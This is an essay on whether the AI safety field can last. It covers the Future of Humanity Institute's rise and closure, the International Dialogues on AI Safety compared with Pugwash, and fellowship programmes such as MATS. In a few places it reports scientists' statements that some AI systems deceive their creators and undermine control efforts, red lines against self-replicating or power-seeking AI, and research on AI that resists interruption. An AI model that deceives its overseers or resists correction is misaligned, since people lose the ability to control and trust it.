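The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded FHI in 2005 with a small part of the more than £70 million that James Martin, an IT entrepreneur who wrote about the future, gave to Oxford. The money was meant to last three years. At first FHI had only three paid researchers besides Bostrom. Sandberg, one of the three, recalls in its final report, *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* (2024), that they sometimes worked on less relevant topics to pay the bills and to produce papers that other academics would recognise. Between 2005 and 2016 FHI's main donors gave a little over £4 million. About 60 per cent came through the Oxford school named after Martin, and the reinsurance company Amlin and private individuals each gave about a fifth.

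Bostrom's 2014 bestseller *Superintelligence*, about AI that far exceeds human abilities, brought FHI much more funding. Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, gave £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. The second grant was about three times what the main donors had given in FHI's first eleven years. By July 2022 Open Philanthropy's grants had passed $20 million, according to EA Forum's *Future of Humanity Institute*. FHI no longer had to please academic funders, but it now relied on the same donor as the rest of the field.

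The institute grew to about 40 staff just before the pandemic. A two-year programme for young researchers and doctoral scholarships, both launched in 2018, brought in newcomers from law, engineering, medicine and zoology.

### The freeze and the closure

In 2020 Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, which housed FHI, stopped it from hiring or raising money. FHI never spent a large part of the £13.3 million. Its biggest team, which studied how governments and companies should manage AI, left the university in 2021 and became the Centre for the Governance of AI. Ough's *Looking Back at the Future of Humanity Institute* reports that FHI was back to its 2017 size by June 2022. In late 2023 the faculty decided not to renew the remaining contracts. Lewis Hammond, an AI researcher at FHI, learned of the closure in March 2024 from a university IT worker, who told him to return his computer.

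Sandberg blames "a gradual suffocation by Faculty bureaucracy". FHI's administrators once counted 308 emails that they had to read or write to spend a small grant that the donor and the university had already approved. In 2020 Jan Kulveit, who led a COVID-19 forecasting project at FHI, wanted to extend it to the whole world. A donor offered to pay, but the expansion never happened. The university found it too difficult to accept the money, partly because Kulveit would have used it to hire outside software engineers.

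Oxford has said little about why it closed FHI. A spokesperson told the Oxford Times (2024) that the university regularly considers "the best structures for conducting our academic research" and had decided to close FHI after doing so. Bostrom told Ough that the university's stated reason was a lack of "operational bandwidth" to manage the institute. In January 2023, Bostrom had published, with an apology, a racist email he wrote in 1996. Oxford suspended him while it investigated, and concluded that August that he did not hold racist views. By his account, he asked whether the email played a part in the closure, and Oxford told him it did not.

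Some former insiders partly blame FHI. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, once its administrator, wrote that it "constantly incurred heavy costs for being uncooperative". Owen Cotton-Barratt, who ran the programme for young researchers, resigned in August 2021 with a letter that described Bostrom as a poor delegator who put his own research ahead of relations with the university. Sandberg admits that FHI put too little work into university politics. FHI also annoyed Oxford by asking Open Philanthropy to press the vice-chancellor for more autonomy. *The Misfit Prodigy* (Ough, 2025) reports, citing one staff member, that in 2019 the staff listed threats to the institute in a shared document, and many suggested trouble with administrators.

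The two accounts are more compatible than either side's tone suggests. FHI had become larger than the faculty that housed it and employed more non-philosophers than philosophers. Sandberg himself gives the faculty's limited capacity to process new hires as one reason the big grant went unspent. But a shortage of administrators doesn't explain everything, because the faculty could have solved that problem by letting FHI move elsewhere. FHI's leaders discussed a move to the physics faculty. It fell through, and they suspected the philosophers of blocking it, though Ough reports no proof. They could have left Oxford, but they valued the university's name too much.

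Better relations with its faculty might not have kept FHI open for long. The Global Priorities Institute, which opened at Oxford in 2018, worked on similar questions in a more conventional way. Of the 13 papers on AI risk that it lists under philosophy, six appeared in academic journals. In 2024 Ough cited it as a comparable group that had survived the same faculty's bureaucracy, but it closed in July 2025, about 15 months after FHI. The institute gave no reason in its closing notice, and money may have mattered more than the faculty did. It too relied on grants, including two from Open Philanthropy totalling about £2.4 million for running costs.

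### A university's name without its protection

A university pays permanent staff from its own income, such as student fees, public money and endowments, and can usually dismiss them only for serious misconduct or through a formal redundancy process. A grant-funded researcher may have the same job title, but an outside donor funds the salary and the contract has an end date, so the university can end the job by letting the contract expire.

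FHI chose to employ people on contracts of two or three years. Sandberg explains that dismissing anyone at Oxford was practically impossible, so short contracts let FHI take a chance on unusual candidates and part with those who did not suit it. About 30 per cent had their contracts extended. He thinks the system favoured people who loved the work over careerists. It probably also put off good researchers with children or a mortgage.

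These contracts did little harm while FHI was growing, but they made the institute very easy to shrink. Suppose 40 people have three-year contracts with evenly spread end dates, and the university stops all hiring. If it extends 30 per cent of the contracts as usual, 12 people are left after three years. If it extends none, everyone leaves within three years without being dismissed.

No one could have closed Pugwash that way, because its professors held permanent posts at many universities. At least one person at the Global Priorities Institute was in a similar position. In *Current plans as the incoming director of the Global Priorities Institute*, Vivalt described taking leave from the University of Toronto to run it, and so had a job to go back to. That did not save the institute, because the Toronto post protected only Vivalt.

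Donors can fund a research institute permanently, but the same money then supports fewer researchers at a time. If Open Philanthropy had put its £13.3 million into an endowment that paid out 4 per cent a year, FHI would have had about £530,000 a year indefinitely. That might have supported five researchers, whereas spending the full sum over a few years could have supported a much larger staff.

Donors also lose much of their say over who gets the jobs. Within four months of closing FHI, Oxford announced a Human-Centered AI Lab in the same faculty, which promised "big-picture thinking" about AI. The lab had entirely new staff and paid more attention to classical philosophy. Ough assumes Oxford meant it to replace FHI. If he is right, the university continued to study the topic after letting go of the people who had spent up to 19 years on it.

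### What outlived the institute

Most of FHI's best-known people stayed in the field but left the university. Toby Ord, a philosopher who wrote a popular book on existential risk, and the researcher Fin Moorhouse joined Forethought, a non-profit based in Oxford but independent of the university. Sandberg went to the Mimir Center, a research institute in Stockholm. Stuart Armstrong co-founded a company trying to build safe AI. Others had left long before the closure, including Jan Leike, who later co-led OpenAI's Superalignment team.

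FHI also left organisations behind. The Centre for the Governance of AI became one of the leading groups in AI governance. Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to start the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge in 2012 and became its first executive director. FHI said in its closing statement that leading AI companies, government agencies, non-profits and academic centres now work on questions that once had only a marginal, insecure place in one philosophy department.

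Many of FHI's ideas are still in use. Bostrom, Sandberg and a colleague named the unilateralist's curse, which bears on how many funders the field should have. FHI also pioneered regular surveys of AI researchers on when they expect machines to match human abilities. Carla Cremer, a former research scholar there, told Ough that a good part of FHI's research was of low quality and may even have harmed people's understanding of global risk. Her criticism helps balance the praise, most of which comes from alumni and admirers, but FHI's people and ideas still lasted.

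FHI's dispersal therefore did much less damage to the field than its closure might suggest. As with OpenAI's disbanded safety team, though, the timing helped, because donors and companies wanted these people in 2021 and 2024. Had there been less interest, the governance team might have found nobody to fund it as an independent group, and some of the others would probably have left the field.

### AI safety in universities now

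FHI had almost no academic peers in 2005. By 2026, several major universities hosted AI safety research. Cambridge has the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which opened in 2016, and the older centre that Ó hÉigeartaigh helped to start. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley in 2016. In Montreal, Yoshua Bengio founded Mila, a large academic AI institute where some researchers work on safety.

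Russell and Bengio are the field's nearest equivalents to Pugwash's physicists, because both had permanent posts and reputations in mainstream AI before they became known for their warnings about it. Some of the senior academics in the dialogues between Chinese and Western scientists are in a similar position. Their doctoral students and junior researchers usually depend on scholarships and grants. If a centre has three professors in permanent posts and 27 people on grants, only the three are sure of their salaries if the grants stop. In a lull, those three matter more than their share of the group, because they could still teach the subject and take on new students when money returned.

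Counting the members of such centres doesn't give a reliable total, because some permanent professors work on safety part of the time without belonging to one, and many members have no permanent post. Even professors with secure jobs may prefer to start projects outside their universities. In 2025, for example, Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero to develop safer kinds of AI.

Current funding does little to create permanent posts. Schmidt Sciences, which funds academic research, was expected to provide only about 1 per cent of the private money for AI safety in 2026. Other donors also support academics, so academia's total share is higher. But most research grants pay for projects, equipment and temporary staff. They help established professors do more safety research but don't add to the number of people who could continue it without grants.

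Young researchers need doctoral places and publications to become candidates for permanent jobs. FHI's scholarship programme was small and ended with the institute, and much of the field's training now happens outside universities. The institute's work on publication lasted longer. AI researchers had doubted that safety was a real science, so FHI's staff began to publish regularly at AI conferences. In 2016, for instance, Armstrong and a co-author presented a conference paper on designing AI systems that do not learn to resist interruption. Hiring committees in computer science give such papers a lot of weight but may ignore an influential post on an internet forum.

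### Are universities too slow to be useful?

Many people in AI safety would not want more of the field to move into universities. Kulveit's forecasts show how a slow administration can waste an urgent opportunity, and the governance team flourished after it left Oxford. Universities also have far less computing power than frontier companies and usually cannot study unreleased models. An academic who spends a year on an experiment may finish with results about a model that hardly anyone still uses. People who hold this view expect that a field based in universities would last longer but contribute less.

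The objection is strong for experiments on the newest models, because companies and well-funded non-profits can run such experiments better. It is much weaker for other work. FHI developed many of its best-known ideas on whiteboards. FHI researcher Owain Evans worked with just two research scholars on a test of whether AI models give truthful answers, and major developers were still using it years later. Academics can also experiment on open-weight models, which anyone can download and are only some months behind the best.

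Speed would also matter less in a lull, when models changed more slowly and money for salaries was scarce. The rules that make a university slow to appoint professors also make it slow to remove them. FHI had to accept slow hiring but got almost none of the security, because its contracts were short. Sandberg advises anyone building a similar institute that long-term funding with few restrictions is worth more than a large sum. That is a good argument for AI safety donors to fund a modest number of permanent posts now, while they have money, and leave the urgent work to faster organisations.

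## The International Dialogues on AI Safety: the closest counterpart to Pugwash

Russell and Bengio, two of the professors best placed to keep working on AI safety through a lull, helped start the field's closest equivalent to Pugwash. In October 2023 they convened the first International Dialogue on AI Safety with Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University in Beijing. Yao, like Bengio, has won the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, and Zhang is a former president of the Chinese technology company Baidu. Chinese and Western scientists have since met for further dialogues in Beijing, Venice, Shanghai and London. The discussions are private, as Pugwash's were, but each meeting ends with a public statement.

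### What the five statements asked for

The first meeting took place at Ditchley Park, a country house near Oxford, just before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Its statement called for coordinated global action on safety research and governance, and made specific technical and policy recommendations. Some of the conveners added their own demands in CHAI's press release, *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy*. Bengio wanted developers to show that their approach was safe before they trained a system, and Russell said that developers who could not show this should not be allowed to build the system.

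In Beijing in March 2024, the group agreed on a set of "red lines" that would prohibit developing AI systems that can copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power, deceive their creators, help build weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks. The next day, the scientists presented the proposal to senior Chinese officials and chief executives. The organisers said the officials were enthusiastic.

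The Venice statement of September 2024, whose recommendations Noema printed in full, described how governments might enforce such limits. An international body would bring together national safety authorities and ensure that states adopted basic precautions, such as a register of advanced models. Developers would have to show their own governments that their systems would not cross the red lines. For the most capable systems, they would submit a "safety case", an argument that the design is unlikely to cause harm, and states could require independent experts to approve it before training continued. The signatories also wanted independent funds for safety and verification research, eventually equal to a third of all spending on AI research and development, which is far more than private donors now give the field.

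The Shanghai meeting in July 2025 was about deception by AI systems. The signatories wrote that some systems already had the ability and the tendency to undermine their creators' attempts to control them. They asked for mandatory safety tests, red lines that an international body could verify, and systems designed to be safe from the start.

In April 2026 the group met at the Royal Society in London and turned to attacks by criminals and terrorists. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) summarises the declaration, and Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) gives the full text. The signatories expected people with very few resources to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year. They wanted a legal compact, not just voluntary promises, in which governments and developers would agree on levels of cyber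 capability that would trigger testing and a delayed release. They also asked for compulsory screening of orders for synthetic DNA, which someone could use to make a pathogen.

The U.S. and Chinese governments may find the London requests easier to accept than the earlier ones. Neither wants terrorists to have these tools, whereas limits on what their own companies may build would affect the competition between the two countries.

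But the scientists' own later statements suggest that developers reached or came close to at least two of the Beijing red lines in little more than two years. The Shanghai signatories described AI systems that already deceive their creators, and the London signatories described systems that can find and exploit flaws in every major operating system and browser. It would be harsh to call the dialogues a failure for this, since the test ban treaty came six years after the first Pugwash conference. AI companies have moved much faster than the negotiators did in the 1950s, however, and a treaty six years from now may come too late to be of much use.

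### Do governments listen?

*Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (FAR.AI, 2024) quotes Zhang as saying after the Venice meeting that many governments, including China's, had used the statements as a credible reference when making policy. He is well placed to know about China, but he is also one of the conveners, and he named no law or policy. Chatham House's *Where scientists can move the needle on global AI safety collaboration* (2024) makes a more modest and safer point, citing the Beijing meeting as evidence that scientists can keep talking while their governments compete.

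In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to continue official talks on AI safety. They also proposed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security (Lim and Kok 2026, *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*). AI was also a subject of Xi Jinping's visit to the White House that month (Hiscott and Hendrycks 2026, *AISN #82*). The Venice signatories had asked for incident reporting two years earlier, and the London signatories wanted the United States and China in particular to coordinate. The dialogues were meant to encourage results like these, but the results are weak evidence that the dialogues caused them.

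One reason for doubt is that other people had been conveying similar messages for longer. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) features R. David Edelman, who by then had spent seven years in a separate unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on AI and national security. In 1957 Pugwash had few rivals. If the International Dialogues closed, Chinese and American experts would still have other ways to meet. That is good for the wider network, but it gives funders less reason to rescue the International Dialogues.

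### A core that returns

*International Dialogues on AI Safety* and IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* both list the people who signed the first four statements. The lists differ on four entries. Together, they name 58 people who signed at least one statement. Others may have attended without being willing or able to sign.

| Dialogue | Signatories | Had signed before | Held a job at an AI company |
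|---|---|---|---|
| Oxford, October 2023 | 20 | – | 0 |
| Beijing, March 2024 | 25 | 12 | 3 |
| Venice, September 2024 | 33 | 19 | 2 |
| Shanghai, July 2025 | 32 | 21 | 3 |

Half of the 58 signatories signed more than one statement, and nine of the 20 who signed in Oxford signed again in Shanghai 21 months later. Seven people signed all four statements: the four conveners, Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins University, and two organisers. The conveners were also all in London in 2026. Pugwash seems to have had a similar core. This one has started well, but three years is too short to show whether it will last as long.

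The participants' standing is similar too. At least 22 of the 58 are professors, although three are assistant professors who may not yet have permanent posts. Geoffrey Hinton, who has won a Turing Award and a Nobel Prize, joined at the second meeting. Like the Pugwash physicists, Hinton, Bengio and Yao were already famous for other work, and none needs the dialogues for a salary or a reputation.

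The Chinese participants also tend to be closer to their government than the Western ones are to theirs, as the Soviet participants in Pugwash were. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, signed three statements, and two people from a research institute under China's industry ministry signed in Shanghai. The Western signatories include former officials such as Mary Robinson, once president of Ireland, but no serving American official. The meetings therefore probably offer better access to the Chinese government than to the American one. They could also face the accusation made against Pugwash, that it served one side's propaganda.

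### A small office and three known donors

The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit founded by Fynn Heide and Conor McGurk, organises the dialogues. It began in 2023 as a project inside FAR.AI, which gave it a legal home and helped it build up its staff. *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025) reports that it had become independent, and *Advancing global action to minimize extreme AI risks* dates the separation to the second half of 2024. The forum had planned the separation from the start, and the meetings continued afterwards. Pugwash, by contrast, lost its first office, which it had borrowed from Cyrus Eaton, after a public quarrel.

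The forum takes no money from AI companies. Its known grants come from three sources:

- Open Philanthropy's *Safe AI Forum operating expenses* records two grants worth $1,167,513 in total.
- Jaan Tallinn gave $500,000 in 2024, according to Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Initiative Committee*.
- Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists $300,000 for 2025 and $150,000 for 2026.

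This comes to about $2.1 million since 2023, or roughly $600,000 a year. The US Pugwash group wanted the equivalent of $410,000 in 1963 and usually got half of it. The forum is therefore richer than its predecessor, though some of its money pays for research on AI policy. Open Philanthropy supplied 55 per cent of the total, so the dialogues depend on one donor, as does the rest of the field. The Packard Foundation, whose fortune came from the computer maker Hewlett-Packard, is useful as a donor from outside the usual AI safety group, but its second grant was half the size of its first. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's list of grants for 2026 does not include the forum.

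Hosts may also cover some of the costs. The Berggruen Institute lent its building in Venice, two Chinese research institutes were partners in Shanghai, and an Oxford University research group co-hosted the London meeting. Academies played a similar part for Pugwash, but under a standing arrangement, and national groups raised money for their own members' travel. The dialogues have so far found a partner for each meeting without a standing commitment from any of them.

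The dialogues also have no national groups like the ones that found new participants for Pugwash, so they rely on a single office to raise money, choose whom to invite and keep the conveners interested. If that office closed, the conveners would still have their jobs as professors, but it is unclear who would organize the next meeting.

National groups would not be hard to start. Concordia AI, whose founder Brian Tse signed the Shanghai statement, already works on AI safety in China, and the Oxford co-hosts could do the same in Britain. A Chinese group would probably need its government's tolerance, and a British or American one would be of little use if it only repeated the work of existing non-profits. Even so, two or three groups that each paid for their own members would make the dialogues much harder to shut down.

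### Younger people, but not yet successors

The dialogues include some younger scientists. Xin Chen, a doctoral student at ETH Zurich, signed three of the first four statements. The Safe AI Forum also mentors junior researchers through the MATS training programme. According to MATS's *Safe AI Forum*, fellows can study how countries should report AI incidents to one another or manage a crisis, and they receive one or two hours of individual supervision a week. In March 2026 Heide took a delegation from the forum to meet Yao and other researchers at Tsinghua's College of Artificial Intelligence.

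Learning to write about crisis management does not teach a fellow how to persuade a Turing Award winner to attend a meeting in Shanghai. The conveners' personal standing attracts the other participants and probably the officials too, and Yao and Hinton are both in their late seventies. Pugwash replaced its founders with other established professors, whom it did not need to train. The dialogues could do the same, since Hadfield and several others have attended often enough to take over. However, all four original conveners are still active, so the dialogues have not yet had to replace any of them.

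### Are the right people in the room?

Governments owned the nuclear weapons that Pugwash discussed, and many of the scientists who attended had helped design them or advised on their use. A professor in 1960 could be independent of the government and still know a great deal about its weapons. Today private companies build the most capable AI models and often keep the newest ones to themselves for months. If their staff do not attend, the dialogues may lack the people who know the most about these models.

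The lists of signatories largely confirm this for Western companies. Six of the 58 signatories worked for AI companies, five of them Chinese companies: the chief executive and chief scientist of Zhipu AI, ByteDance's head of research, the chief executive of RealAI and a co-founder of StepFun. The sixth was Sam Bowman of Anthropic, who is also an associate professor at New York University and signed in both Venice and Shanghai. Nobody from OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Meta signed any of the four statements. The scientists also met executives of Chinese companies after the talks in Beijing and Shanghai, but the organisers describe no similar meeting with the heads of American companies. The dialogues have thus reached the Chinese industry much better than the American one, which has the most capable models.

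Nathan Gardels, Noema's editor, would see the companies' absence as a strength. He argued after the Venice meeting that only disinterested scientists who know the technology from the inside have the moral weight to restrain the companies and governments racing to build it. The Pugwash physicists came close to being both disinterested and insiders. That is harder in AI, because a professor with no stake in a company has usually not seen its unreleased models, and Bowman, who has inside knowledge, is paid by Anthropic.

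Another reply is that the scientists need only persuade governments, because governments can still regulate companies. The statements are mostly addressed to states, and their proposals would force developers to reveal more. This approach works for a general demand such as compulsory testing, but less well for details such as the threshold for delaying a model, which nobody can set sensibly without knowing what the latest models can do and how well the companies' safeguards work.

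Company researchers do take part in other discussions. The Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026) came out of a scientific exchange that the Singaporean government organised in May. Participants included a Huawei employee and Xudong Pan of Fudan University, who had signed the Shanghai statement. The July open letter *Pacing the Frontier* now has 1,386 signatories, all of whom work for frontier companies. Their call for international action is much like what the professors have wanted since 2023, but the two groups have so far made their cases largely separately.

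The obvious improvement would be to invite a dozen of those employees to the next dialogue. Lim and Kok describe a relationship troubled by mistrust and accusations of AI theft, so an American researcher who talked privately with Chinese competitors could be suspected of leaking secrets. Their employers might forbid them to attend. Pugwash's physicists discussed a test ban without revealing bomb designs, and AI researchers could probably compare ways of testing for deception without revealing how to train a better model. But it is harder to separate safe topics from sensitive ones in AI, because a method for finding a model's weaknesses can also help make it more capable.

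## MATS and other training programmes: recruitment and turnover

The International Dialogues, like Pugwash, can invite professors already known for other work. Most AI safety organisations need full-time staff with skills that universities have rarely taught, so the field has built its own training system. The field's staying power depends partly on how many trainees stay, and on who would train new ones if funding ran short.

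### From student group to fellowship

Many people first take an interest in AI safety through a university group. Kairos, a non-profit that started in 2024, funds the students who organise these groups and finds them mentors. Its programme has grown from 15 organisers a semester to over 100, according to Kairos (2026). A newcomer may then take a short course on the basic ideas, such as those BlueDot Impact offers, and try some supervised research. Kairos runs the largest supervised research programme, SPAR, and expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round. The most selective programmes are fellowships that can lead directly to a job.

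MATS is one of the largest and most prestigious of these fellowships. It began in the winter of 2021–22 with about five people from the course that later became BlueDot's. One of them, Ryan Kidd, is now its co-executive director and described the programme in a January 2026 interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast, *Building & Scaling the AI Safety Research Community*. Fellows spend about three months on a project with a mentor, usually a researcher at an AI company, a non-profit or a government institute. For summer 2026, MATS offered each fellow $15,000, up to $12,000 for computing, and free housing and meals. About three quarters stay on for another six months or longer. The median fellow is 27. A fifth have no degree yet, and about 15 per cent have a doctorate.

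MATS has grown quickly. Its first four programmes, up to summer 2023, had roughly 157 alumni, judging by the response rate of a later survey. By January 2026 the published total was 446, so the next four programmes averaged about 72 fellows each, compared with 39 for the first four. In summer 2026 MATS made about 120 offers, and it is moving from two programmes a year to three. If all three are as large as the summer one, the yearly intake will rise from about 145 to 360.

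Applications have grown faster still. Some years ago Kidd put the acceptance rate at about 15 per cent, but in January 2026 he put it at 4 or 5 per cent of everyone who filled in the first form, or about 7 per cent of those who completed the process. About 2,200 people applied for summer 2026. MATS used a language model to reject those who clearly fell short and to score the rest, and mentors then chose from the best 600 or so.

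### Where the fellows go, and who did not answer

MATS reports that about 80 per cent of its alumni work directly in AI safety or security, and that around 10 per cent have co-founded an organisation or research team. The 80 per cent includes independent researchers who live on grants.

For its last full outcome report, MATS surveyed alumni of its first four programmes in early to mid 2024, and 72 of them, or 46 per cent, replied. Of these, 49 per cent had jobs or internships in alignment, which tries to make AI systems do what people want, or control, which tries to contain those that do not. Another 29 per cent were doing alignment research independently. Alumni who had left the field had the least reason to reply. If none of those who did not reply still worked on AI safety, the share for all alumni was 36 per cent, and if all of them did, it was 90 per cent.

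A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, drew 123 replies, a response rate of a little over a quarter if MATS wrote to all alumni. In eight of the nine cohorts in the analysis, at least 90 per cent of respondents said they worked at an AI safety organisation. MATS warns that engaged and successful alumni were more likely to reply. Its written summary gives a lower range, from 50 to over 80 per cent, and doesn't explain the difference.

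For *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Christopher Clay avoided the problem of unanswered surveys by reading the LinkedIn profiles of 647 alumni of nine fellowships, including 218 from MATS. He too found that about 80 per cent still worked in AI safety. However, he had no formal definition of AI safety work, judged cases quickly with some help from AI tools, and calls the result directional. His method also misses alumni who did not list their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have changed careers may well leave it out. Both estimates of 80 per cent could therefore be too high for similar reasons.

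Other programmes publish less. *Do AI safety talent programmes work?* (Thomas-Walters, 2026), an evaluation specialist's audit of 17 of them, found that only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. None had compared its participants with similar people who did not take part. BlueDot has raised $35 million and says that a quarter of its graduates find "impactful roles" within six months, but it does not define the term. Kairos checked by hand that around 80 people had gone from its programmes into full-time jobs at core AI safety organisations, but it did not say how many people it had started with.

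Thomas-Walters was asking whether the programmes cause people to enter the field. In MATS's 2024 alumni survey, 30 per cent said they would have taken part without a stipend. They might have found their way into AI safety anyway, in which case MATS deserves less credit for their careers. The same finding is encouraging for staying power, because people who would work unpaid for three months seem more likely than most to stay when salaries fall, although few could work unpaid for three years.

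### How new is the field?

Kidd told Cognitive Revolution that the field was growing by about 25 per cent a year, a figure he took from Stephen McAleese. In 2022 McAleese estimated that about 300 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and 100 on other work in the field, such as policy and advocacy. In September 2025 he estimated about 600 in technical work and 500 in other work.

McAleese listed organisations and guessed, from their staff pages and publications, how many people in each worked on safety. His count leaves out people whose employers do not call themselves AI safety groups, including many academics. A researcher at Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI told him that it had about 18 technical safety staff, not the 10 he had counted, and that several Chinese institutes were missing. His figure of 40 for Anthropic also looks low. Other errors inflate the total. He included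 25 staff from the Leverhulme Centre in Cambridge, but a member of the centre thought that perhaps a quarter of its work belonged in the count. On balance, the total is probably too small.

The growth between the two counts is less certain than either total because the 2025 list is longer. Of the 489 people on the 2025 non-technical list, 294 worked for organisations that already existed in 2022, when McAleese counted only 100 people doing non-technical work in the whole field. Those organisations have probably grown since, but the 2022 count almost certainly missed some of their staff.

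This affects estimates of how long people have been in the field. Suppose the field had 400 people in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. If nobody left, 700 of the 1,100 (64 per cent) had joined within those three years. If 10 per cent of the original group left each year, only 292 remained and newcomers made up 73 per cent. The table also includes a starting point of 600 people, which is roughly what the 2022 total would be if the older non-technical organisations had already had as many staff as in 2025.

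| People in the field in 2022 | Share with under three years, if nobody left | If 10% of the 2022 group left each year | If 20% left each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 64% | 73% | 81% |
| 600 | 45% | 60% | 72% |

The 2025 list allows a check independent of the earlier count. About 440 of its 1,100 people, or 40 per cent, worked for organisations founded in 2023 or later. Some of them had moved from older groups, but many people at older groups were also new, so a newcomer share of between half and three quarters seems reasonable. Nobody seems to have published a comparable count for 2026. At 25 per cent growth, the field would have had nearly 1,400 people by September 2026, and it may have grown faster given how much its funding has risen.

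Most people in the field, then, probably joined during the boom that began with ChatGPT. On the lower starting figure, between about 290 and 400 people had worked in it for more than three years. They remember which research ideas failed and how the field coped with the loss of FTX's money, and many of them supervise newcomers, so losing 100 of them would do more harm than losing 100 recent recruits.

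Newcomers may also have joined because the danger felt close, and those who changed career for that reason might change back if a lull made it feel distant. Kairos used to expect its best people to take one to three years to start doing useful work, and now expects five to nine months. It thinks this is mainly because people feel more urgency, which has led some to drop out of university or leave well-paid jobs. Applications to SPAR rose from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months, and many applicants mentioned recent events such as the arrival of Anthropic's Claude Mythos model.

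Many safety researchers would find it easy to leave the field as long as AI companies were hiring. Kidd guessed that a junior software engineer at a frontier company earns around $350,000, while FAR.AI, a non-profit, paid research scientists $100,000 to $170,000. The skills are similar, so a safety researcher whose grant runs out can often earn more by developing AI. People who gave up a degree to join the field have less to fall back on, so they might stay longer, or they might have to take whatever work they could get.

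### What is known about people leaving

There is little evidence on how many people leave the field. Clay says his data could show what share of fellows are still in it after one, two and three years, but he has not yet calculated this. MATS's outcome reports do not give these figures either. The 80 per cent estimate implies a rough rate. If the average alumnus left MATS two years ago and a fifth are no longer in the field, the field has been losing about 11 per cent of them a year. Some of that fifth never had a job in AI safety, which would lower the true rate, but the missing survey answers could raise it. The estimate also covers boom years, when there were many new jobs to move to.

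More is known about alumni who went on to make AI more capable. In the 2024 survey, one of the 72 respondents did such work. Two more alumni who did it answered too late to be counted, and two of the three worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. MATS's longer-run career data show a much higher share, with one alumnus in capabilities work for every eight in safety, or about a tenth of the total if 80 per cent are in safety. Clay estimated that 4.5 per cent of the fellows in his sample worked at frontier companies outside the safety teams, but the sample includes governance and journalism fellowships, whose alumni are less likely to build models.

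These numbers do not cover moves from non-profits to the safety teams of frontier companies, such as Joe Carlsmith's from Open Philanthropy to Anthropic. Surveys that record only whether someone works on AI safety would count Carlsmith as having stayed, though his job now depends on a company's budget.

Comments from alumni suggest that some leave because they cannot find secure work. One wrote in the 2024 survey that they had applied for years to any suitable AI safety job, and had tried short grants but found them too stressful. Another had become a postdoctoral researcher on other subjects and thought about alignment in their spare time. The second would count as a loss in most statistics, but might return if a suitable job came up.

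Thomas-Walters has proposed a cheap way to test whether training programmes lead people to work on AI safety. Programmes already hold scores for everyone who applied, so they could compare applicants just above the cut-off with those just below it, using public profiles to see who works on AI safety 18 months later. Individual programmes are too small for this to give clear results, so they would have to pool their data. If they kept checking these profiles for five years, they would also have the field's first good retention figures.

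In the discussion that followed, Kidd said that MATS mainly tries to get people into the field faster, and that studies take too long when powerful AI may be a few years away. He also pointed out that mentors choose the fellows and would not accept a lottery. This is a fair objection to a commenter's suggestion of assigning places at random, but Thomas-Walters's plan would not change how mentors choose. MATS is working on a new analysis of its impact. In September 2026 it advertised for someone to follow its fellows' careers, and MATS's *Impact Analyst* (2026) describes the organisation's view of its own impact as "still more qualitative than it should be".

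### Scattering, or never handing over

Nuclear policy's leaders have been in place for decades, and the field may quickly lose their knowledge when they die. AI safety, by contrast, has plenty of possible successors, but its members could disperse before those successors have learned enough to carry on without their seniors.

The AI safety field already trains far more people than it can employ. Thomas-Walters quotes an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. A field of 1,100 people that grows by 25 per cent and replaces another 10 per cent has about 385 openings a year, or one for every five or six of these fellows. Even if the field were twice as large as McAleese found, there would be only about one opening for every three fellows. Some fellows return to their studies and others do two programmes, so the mismatch is less severe than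 these ratios suggest. In Clay's data, 11 per cent of fellows went on to another fellowship.

These surplus trainees could be an advantage in a lull, because several thousand people working outside the field would know its basic ideas and some of the people in it, and would be easier to recruit than strangers. Their technical knowledge would become outdated, though more slowly if AI progress had also stalled. Someone would have to keep in touch with them. Kairos is building a database of trainees and job applicants to help organisations find staff, and it could be used for this too if someone maintained it during the lull.

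Friendships and working relationships may also hold part of the field together. In the 2024 survey, 63 per cent of respondents had met a research collaborator through MATS, and 82 per cent considered the other fellows a large part of the programme's value or the most valuable part. Taylor found that a shared culture helped the National Woman's Party survive, and MATS seems to create a similar culture among people who live and work together for three months. But Taylor's activists had been members for decades, and a fellowship of three to nine months is a much shorter test of commitment. MATS also selects fellows more for research skill than for patience.

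The field lacks experienced people to teach and organise. Kidd says that strong mentors are much rarer than strong fellows, and that one manager on Anthropic's alignment team had 18 direct reports. Researchers who can run experiments find jobs most easily, but he expects demand to shift towards people who can manage others. Kairos thinks the largest gap is now in generalists who can start and run organisations. Pugwash owed much of its survival to a few long-serving organisers, so a shortage of such people would weaken the field in a lull. In response, Kairos has started a residency for generalists, and in autumn 2026 MATS added a track for people who want to found organisations or build up the field, though neither will produce someone with a decade's experience for several years.

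### Could training continue without its present donors?

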